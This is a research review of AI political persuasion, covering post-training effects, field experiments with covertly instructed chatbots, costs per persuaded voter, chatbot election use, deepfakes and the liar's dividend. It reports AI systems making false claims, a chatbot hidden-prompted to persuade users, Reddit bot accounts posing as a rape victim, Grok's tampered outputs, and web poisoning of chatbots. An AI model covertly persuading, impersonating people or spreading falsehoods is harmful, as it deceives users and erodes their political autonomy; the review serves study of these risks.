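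Post-training, in which a company trains a model further for a particular purpose after building it, affected persuasiveness more than the model's size did. Hackenburg and Margetts report that post-training on conversations that had changed people's minds raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and made a small, freely available model as persuasive as much larger commercial ones. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to remain limited to a few companies.

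Personalisation added less than one point. This is evidence against the theory behind Cambridge Analytica and against forecasts that AI would win elections by fitting each message to its reader's profile. But even without a profile, a chatbot adapts to each person by answering the objections they raise, which may partly explain why conversations persuade more than written messages. The study also based its personalisation on people's demographics and stated attitudes, whereas an assistant that has talked with someone for a year would have much more information about them.

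Chen and colleagues' benchmark results partly conflict with the emphasis on facts. They used the same information prompt as the *Levers* study and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly associated with how far people's views moved. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with it.

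The causation in that last association could easily run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a politician to someone who already seems convinced. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that assigning people at random to a conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but that what the two then say depends partly on the person. The result for the prompt does not have this weakness, because Chen and colleagues assigned the prompts at random. An instruction to use facts therefore does not always work. The finding that constrained AI loses its advantage is more reliable, though the constraint changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of facts.

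Waldron reports that, in an experiment by Rand and others, an AI's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. This result counts against the suspicion that chatbots persuade because users treat them as authorities.

### More facts, more of them false

The instructions and training that made models more persuasive in the *Levers* study also made them less accurate. Science News reports that about 80% of the claims by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were accurate under other strategies, but only about 60% were accurate when it was told to pack in facts. Rand attributes this drop to chatbots eventually running out of good facts when pushed for more.

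In the debater study, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 Americans in which persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards an answer. For each question, persuaders were told at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the best human persuaders earned a bonus worth twice their basic pay. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans both when it told the truth, which raised quiz takers' scores, and when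 it lied, which lowered them. Lying is easy in a quiz on obscure trivia, however, because people have few beliefs of their own to defend.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, despite an instruction to stick to facts. If two rival campaigns used the same model, one campaign's voters might therefore end up more misinformed than the other's, even if neither campaign intended it.

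### From opinions to signatures

Most of these studies measured opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model argued for real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to the welfare of pigs, without disclosing that its purpose was to persuade. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form.

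The conversation raised the rate of petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised the average donation to the organisation by 8p. People in the AI group clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for the organisation, though that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was only 0.18. With eight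 strategies, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the study can't show that the two are unrelated. The direct comparison between strategies is better evidence that facts are less effective at prompting action than at changing opinion.

Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The AI seems to have changed some people's minds and gotten others to act on views they already held. An election forecast would need to treat the second effect like efforts to raise turnout. Because voting takes far more effort than signing, the signing effect of nearly 20 points can't show how large a turnout effect would be.

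### Are newer models more persuasive?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to contradict the claim that AI is more persuasive than people. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, well within the range expected by chance.

Their search ended in May 2025 and the studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so one explanation is that AI has since improved. Tadepalli (2026) takes this view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describing a clear trajectory from parity to superiority. But the studies' format probably matters as much. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single written messages, several of them under 200 words, which gave AI no chance to use its speed. One would expect parity under those conditions, given the later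 tie between debaters and constrained AI.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject explained why results differed. No factor was significant alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. With only twelve estimates, several factors together can fit well by chance, so this figure isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark provides a more direct test. Their group had found no significant difference between a chatbot using an earlier Claude model and a campaign video. In a similar setting in August 2025, all four models they tested did better than the videos. In November 2025 they tested newer models from three of the four companies. The raw effects can't be compared, because the chatbot in the second experiment always had to argue against the participant's existing view. But Grok 4 was in both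 experiments, so the table divides each model's effect on opinions about the minimum wage by Grok 4's effect in the same experiment.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 1.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 1.56 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.11 | Gemini 3: 1.27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.92 | GPT-5: 1.36 |

All three companies' newer models did better relative to Grok than their older ones. This is only suggestive, because each ratio has a wide margin of error and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lighter model than Gemini 3. But it is consistent with the *Levers* study, which compared two versions of the same model, equal in size and released seven months apart. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in the computing used to build a model. That points to changes in post-training, which companies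 revise often, so persuasiveness could jump or fall between releases without any visible change in a model's general ability.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their data show that recent models persuade well, but there are too few data to separate the effect of capability from that of training. Data collection for the debater study ended in May 2026, so it does not cover models released since then.

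### What the design leaves out

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid. Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded people who failed a test of engagement. Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find people willing to discuss politics with a machine. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 advertising test, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the $1 offer accepted it. Simon cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. AI is therefore between 1.3 and 2.1 times as cost-effective, which is useful to a campaign but far less than one would expect from the near-zero cost of the conversation itself.

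The AI also argued unopposed. Participants in the election experiments had already heard from both sides, but during the conversation nobody pointed out what the chatbot left out or got wrong. None of the main studies had a second AI argue the other side to the same person. Such an experiment would be cheap, and it would show whether the effects of two good persuaders cancel out or whether people end up with whichever view they heard last.

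Most of the headline figures were measured minutes after the conversation. News Central TV reports that about half the effect remained after a month in the British study and about a third in the American one. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

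About 14% of AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas an effect that halved every month would have fallen to 0.1% of its original size. The effect therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. This comparison is rough because it combines two studies on different issues. Changes to some beliefs may also last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

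Another doubt about survey experiments is that participants may report the opinion they think the researcher wants. The effect that remained after ten months makes this less likely to explain the whole result because, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, politeness is unlikely to last that long. Politeness could still account for some of the 11 points that disappeared.

Public awareness may reduce these effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before going through the standard procedure, and the warning gave them some protection. A label alone seems to do less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

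The size of the effect also depends heavily on whether researchers arranged the conversation. Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation they arranged had about ten times the effect of their eight-week covert test, although both were about a basic income.

### What a determined persuader could add

The experiments may also understate what AI can do. Researchers have to obtain consent, tell participants the truth afterwards and avoid harming them. Linch argues that these rules, along with practical limits, prevent lab studies from drawing out models' full abilities, whereas someone using AI to seize power or defraud people would ignore the rules.

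Linch's main example is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had its models write arguments like those on the forum and paid people to rate them. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used AI accounts to post comments on the forum itself. Some of these accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds.

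The example shows that an unscrupulous persuader can use tactics that no ethics committee would approve. It does not show how much those tactics add, because in one test paid raters judged the quality of arguments, while the other measured whether real users changed their minds. The forum's users had also asked to be persuaded.

Freedom to make up facts may add less to an AI's persuasiveness than one would expect, since the models in approved experiments already made many false claims and participants rarely noticed. Freedom to lie about who is speaking could matter more. All the persuaders in the debater study were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends can be unusually effective. None of these experiments tested an AI that passed for a friend over several months. Google DeepMind (2026) has released materials for studying harmful manipulation in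 the lab, but warns that behaviour there does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

A determined actor could also optimise harder than the researchers, who used a plain prompt. In the *Levers* study, the most heavily optimised model moved people who had opposed its position by 25 points, according to Waldron. A campaign could keep testing and retraining a model in the same way to change opinions. Optimisation may do less to get people to act, since the best of the eight strategies in the petition study beat the worst by only 7.5 points.

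Better tactics and training mostly raise the chance that people accept a message once they have seen it. They do less to make people start the conversation, though a convincing false identity could help with that too. Linch accepts that models may have hidden abilities but gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects outside the lab than to the experiments, and so places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. That estimate looks too low for one-off typed conversations, which are what the experiments tested.

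## What chatbots do to opinion in ordinary use

In the experiments where AI systems moved opinion by ten points or more, researchers had paid people to discuss an assigned subject. People who use a chatbot on their own usually want help with something else. A company that wanted to change their politics would have to bring politics up, and it could easily do so clumsily. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment that tested a much subtler attempt.

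### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and an app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

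- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.
- Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes, and to add a sentence or two in its favor, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was to leave the subject alone. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

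The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question.

The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from almost zero to 0.069, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect is small than that it exists. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect.

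### Where the effect was lost

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the tenfold gap between the two effects.

| Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations | Increase from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone assigned to the covert chatbot | 0.034 | |
| Those it actually argued with | 0.068 | 2.0 times |
| Those it argued with, if an opening for the subject came up in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.1 times |
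| One open conversation, measured at once | 0.36 | 2.6 times |

The first increase reflects how many people the chatbot reached. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. Some others saw a mention that did not argue the assigned side. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks without those additions. Arguments for basic income were also easier to work into conversations than arguments against it.

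The next increase probably reflects the effect fading over time, since many participants had last encountered the argument days or weeks before the survey. This row is the least reliable, because the researchers did not randomise who talked about money the day before, and its margin of error is wide. The last increase is probably due mostly to a stronger message. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

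Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely persuasive conversations arise in ordinary use. By their figures, though, the average effect would still have been only about 0.07, twice what they found, even if the chatbot had argued with every participant and all had responded like those it did reach.

More exposure did not produce a larger effect either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, although they later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78. This is weak evidence that repetition is useless. The average covert participant had about 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if each one added the same amount, the gap between the two groups should have been only about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly a third of the margin of error.

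An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert persuasion can work when people actually discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine.

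Differences in who takes part may also explain some of the gap between laboratory studies and ordinary life. Before their main study, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on Prolific. Attitudes moved by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the voters they had recruited by email. The voters had also answered questions about basic income for weeks, which may have settled their opinions. But when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people recruited through Prolific also seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms.

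### What users noticed

Participants noticed even the restrained instruction. Compared with people using the unmodified chatbot, the covert group rated theirs as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Reactions to the open conversation were about eleven times as strong as these. People rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased and 1.55 more persuasive in intent than a neutral chat. It was also about ten times as effective, which fits Velez and colleagues' argument that a company would have to persuade more obviously to persuade more. But two data points can't establish a general trade-off, and better training might produce arguments that work without attracting attention.

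The commercial cost is also uncertain. The covert group said they were less inclined to continue, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform about as much. Because the researchers paid them to have ten conversations a week, the study could not show how many would have left a commercial product.

### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. The payments and home-page suggestions created extra chances to raise the topic, and a familiar partisan subject would have been harder to argue about and often harder to introduce. Everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, so a company pushing a view on abortion would have had about a hundredth as many natural chances to raise it.

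Other features of the study, however, suggest that the effect could be larger in practice. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information. A company could also slant its assistant towards one party across many issues, which would give it more opportunities to persuade but also give outside auditors more answers to check.

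The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was so small. The sample was unusual, with about three registered Democrats for every registered Republican and above-average turnout in past elections.

Despite these limits, the estimate is probably about right, or a little high, for a cautious company that has to bring up a subject its users did not ask about. It is a poor guide to what a slanted assistant could do when someone asks it how to vote, because that conversation would be longer and the user would have chosen the subject.

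### What a persuaded voter costs

A company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention, but a campaign has to pay for it. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost by running ads on Meta's platforms for conversations with a chatbot, with and without a $1 payment, and by calculating what Prolific would charge. They assumed each conversation would have the five-point effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment.

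| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Unskippable YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

For the chatbot on Prolific, for example, the cost is $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48, per change of opinion about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, not per changed vote.

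The assumptions behind the cost comparison favour chatbots. The political video also had a lasting effect of about five points in the survey experiment, but Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of it would remain outside the experiment, the lowest of their experts' estimates. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the experts' median of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues also used an advertising price of $50 per thousand views, a figure from political practitioners, while the prices in Google's own data were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices the advert would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1% assumption. Reports that AI persuades voters at half to three-quarters of the usual cost therefore depend on a choice of assumptions that could easily have favoured the advert instead.

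The estimate is more useful as a breakdown of costs. The AI cost only five cents per conversation to run, so making it free would lower the cost per persuaded voter by just $1. Nearly all the rest of the money goes to finding people and getting them to talk.

Finding people who will talk to a chatbot is also hard at scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the $1 Meta advert to a thousand people led to about nine conversations, which implies 0.44 persuaded voters, compared with 0.5 for a thousand views of the YouTube advert. Even assuming a chatbot conversation has a hundred times the effect of an advert, that advantage disappears because 99% of people ignore the invitation.

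### How often people raise politics

When a voter starts a conversation about politics with a chatbot, a campaign does not have to pay to reach them, and the chatbot does not have to find a way to raise the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations with its assistant Claude in the last full week of September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations. These figures depend on an AI model's classifications, because Anthropic has Claude read the conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one.

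Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, similarly finds that politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20%.

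The rise on Election Day was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude that day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. A September average therefore understates how often people consult an assistant when they are about to vote. Persuasion that day would also have little time to fade before people voted.

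Most of these people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, the kinds of contest in which campaigns persuade most easily. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for a county court.

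In surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in March and April 2026, only 3% to 4% of American adults said they had used Claude in the past week. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 8% of adults said they were consulting a chatbot of any kind about the midterms. Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to the local news site report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The last group is about 3% of adults, or around 8 million people.

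That can be consistent with 0.01% of conversations, because people who use a chatbot often have hundreds of conversations. By Pew's figures, about 6% of chatbot users wanted suggestions on how to choose. If each of them asked once during a campaign in which the average user had 200 conversations, those requests would make up only 0.03% of the total. Pew's wording was also broader than a direct request for a recommendation. A forecaster estimating how many voters an assistant could influence should use the share of people, because the share of conversations makes the number look tiny.

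NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his principles and asked which candidates matched them, though he called it "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving them more confident but not better informed.

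A direct recommendation can also serve a goal the voter has set. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the run-off for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate, Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman reached the run-off, and Pratt was eliminated.

Neither voter was resisting persuasion. If the company behind the assistant had slanted its answers, the voters would have had little reason to suspect it and might have followed the assistant's advice. No published field experiment appears to have measured how far a slanted assistant can sway people who ask it about an election, so neither the covert test's 0.034 nor the open test's 0.36 applies directly to them.

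### Labels, warnings and suspicion

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make no difference to how much it changes their opinions. In their first survey experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. Its effect differed between the two groups by 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.02 points after five weeks.

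Warning people that a chatbot may have been instructed to persuade them works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing or another political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue gave no detectable extra protection. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

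This notice may work where a label fails because people care more about what a speaker wants than about who the speaker is. The protection would probably be weaker in ordinary use, since participants read the notice just before the conversation, whereas people tend to stop reading a notice they see every day. The notice also removes only about half of the effect.

Chatbots also seem to persuade less when people think the chatbot is politically biased, according to a 2026 experiment by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison that Velez and colleagues cite. If so, a company whose chatbot pushes its views too openly could change fewer minds and also lose some users.

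People also disapprove of campaigns that use AI in this way. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a hypothetical conversation with a campaign. They varied whether the conversation would be with a human or a chatbot and whether it was meant to inform or persuade. Respondents in both countries rated contact by AI as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and it lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it. Openly persuasive contact had similar effects.

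Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such reactions could limit how many people AI campaigns reach. Their most direct measure of this, willingness to take part, provides little support, since it was the only one of their six outcomes without a consistent penalty for AI. Respondents were also judging a description, and people may react differently when a useful assistant mentions politics halfway through a conversation about their taxes.

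### An old gap between experiments and daily life

Researchers found a similar gap long before chatbots. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments changed opinions so much more than surveys suggested the mass media did. Experimenters had a captive audience, while people in daily life mostly chose messages they already agreed with. Experimenters also tended to pick topics on which people held weak opinions, and to measure the effect soon afterwards. Most experiments on AI persuasion share these features.

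The experiment by Velez and colleagues helps separate Hovland's explanations because it tested both kinds of persuasion on the same topic, with people from the same sample. Weakly held opinions and unusually persuadable volunteers therefore can't explain the tenfold gap within the study, though they may make both effects larger than they would be elsewhere. The remaining explanations are how many people the argument reached, how forcefully it was put and how long ago they heard it.

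Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit found a similar pattern in 2010 when they compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Giving people the information in a survey changed their knowledge and attitudes, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people exposed to news coverage of the same facts. Even in that group, the effects were smaller than in the surveys. In the chatbot study, too, people who received the argument moved much less than those in the arranged conversation.

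Laboratory results still help show which treatments work better than others. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reviewed experiments run both in the laboratory and in the field, and in 2015 reported a strong correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results. Even with a correlation that high, the effects can still differ greatly in size. The covert chatbot had about 9% of the effect of the open conversation, which happens to be close to the 14% that Chen and colleagues' median expert expected for a YouTube advert.

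## Harms that experiments on votes could miss

Most of the experiments described so far measure whether a message changed people's opinions or votes. Several writers who accept that AI has changed few votes still expect serious harm, in ways these experiments would miss. People might stop believing true information, or the owner of a popular assistant might slant its answers. An assistant might gain influence over people who use it for years, crowds of AI accounts might fake public agreement, and future systems might persuade better than any human can. There is much more evidence for some of these possibilities than for others.

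### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford's law school, worries more about people dismissing something real as a deepfake than about AI-generated media duping voters (Walker, 2026, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*). The advantage a politician gains by doing this is called the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians, all now out of office, said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

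| Scandal | What the researchers compared | Gain in support, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Claim about uncertainty, against silence | 0.17 |
| Text | Claim blaming opponents, against silence | 0.21 |
| Video | Either claim, against silence | 0.14 in one test, none detected in the other three |
| Text | Claim about uncertainty, against an apology | 0.10 |
| Text | Claim about uncertainty, against a plain denial | 0.06, possibly zero |

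The gains against written reports are large for a single statement. In the first study, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

It is less clear that deepfakes have made lying more rewarding. Politicians could always deny saying something, and Schiff and colleagues could not show that blaming misinformation works better than a plain denial. They point out that plain denials may also work better than they used to, but their experiments could not test this.

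Their data end in November 2022, before convincing AI video became easy to make, so the weak results for video may be out of date. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Participants saw genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech and an allegation that the politician was drunk. Those who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology.

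A politician who apologises admits the offence, however, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent or simply denied it. Much of the 1.2 points may therefore come from the damage done by confessing. In Grohmann and colleagues' breakdown, only 0.20 of the 1.2 points came from a stronger belief that someone had manipulated the video. Their most worrying result may be that viewers were unsure whether a video was genuine even after an apology. On a scale where 4 meant "undecided", people who had read one politician's apology still gave his genuine video an average of 4.09.

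People can also use this excuse without a politician suggesting it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper about Sudan, argues that people reject correct but unwelcome information by assuming it might be a deepfake.

Researchers could test whether the danger is growing by repeating the video experiments every year with new scandals, using silence and plain denial as comparisons. If the gain against video rose towards the 0.2 found for text, that would support Persily. If it stayed near zero after a campaign with as many AI adverts as the 2026 midterms, his fear would look exaggerated.

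### Trust in true news

False claims about deepfakes might also lower trust in journalism generally, but the experiments provide little sign of it. Schiff and colleagues found no loss of trust in the media compared with when the politician stayed silent. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms what journalists reported. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference even compared with an apology.

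The best evidence from outside a survey comes from 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026) gave each reader one of two picture quizzes. About half had to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and on average they got only 28% of the questions right. The rest had a much easier quiz on where news pictures were taken.

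The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and social media platforms, including the newspaper itself, by 0.05. Yet among the roughly 6,000 readers whose behaviour the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more over the next three days. Five months later, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4% of the others. Campante and colleagues argue that this happened because a careful newspaper becomes more valuable when everything else becomes harder to trust.

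Lower trust therefore needn't make people abandon reliable news. But 94% of these readers already subscribed to a respected newspaper, and the extra visits came from heavy readers. People without a trusted source might instead believe less of everything.

Simon and Altay think that alarm about AI could do similar damage. If voters believe that AI corrupts elections, they may reject a close result or decide that voting is pointless. They cite a survey in which four in five Americans expressed some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. Those who followed more AI news worried more, but this could be because worried people seek out such news. The German quiz is a better test because it in effect alarmed a randomly chosen group, and its effect on trust was small. In a follow-up survey a year later, with a different and smaller sample, the two groups were about equally concerned. Years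 of headlines could have a larger effect than one quiz, but so far the case that alarm causes serious harm is no stronger than the case for many of the warnings Simon and Altay criticise.

They also argue that attention to swung elections can crowd out attention to other harms, such as AI-generated nude images used to humiliate women in politics. This seems right. If such images lead a woman not to stand for office, they change the election, but an experiment on voting intention would never detect this harm because no voter has changed their mind.

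Simon suspects that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will reduce trust in them more than AI persuasion will. If similar councils or newspapers adopted AI at different times, researchers could test this by checking whether trust fell first in the early adopters.

A fall in trust is not always harmful, because some sources deserve less trust. Researchers can separate useful caution from damage by showing people both genuine and fake clips. People who have become better at spotting fakes will believe fewer of the fake clips, while those who have become generally distrustful will also reject genuine ones. Persistent growth in the number of generally distrustful people would be much better evidence of harm than surveys showing that people are worried.

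### Owners and outsiders who tilt an assistant

German radio began helping the Nazis within weeks of Hitler taking control of it. A company with a popular AI assistant could change what the assistant tells millions of people even faster, by editing its instructions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a commercial version of this danger, in which people come to defer to chatbots and companies sell control over the chatbots' biases to the highest bidder.

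Grok's outbursts about South Africa in May 2025 came from a change of this kind. xAI said that someone had altered the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish the instructions in future. Users had noticed almost at once because the change was so clumsy. That July, users could also see from the searches Grok displayed that a new version sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering questions on divisive subjects. If a company biased its assistant more carefully, users might not notice.

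The nearest experimental evidence on such an assistant comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. Models that argued for the theory substantially raised belief in it. Participants also rated these models as more informative than the ones that argued against it, and came away with more trust in AI. Users in Velez and colleagues' study did rate the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased, but people can't be relied on to dislike an assistant that misleads them.

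Later corrections reversed the effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. These defences work against a customer who misuses someone else's model, but less well against the model's owner, who can remove the instruction or train away the refusals.

Outsiders can try to influence an assistant by filling the web with text for it to find in searches or train on. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda about a third of the time. One of these claims was that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that four chatbots repeated such disinformation in only about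 5% of their answers.

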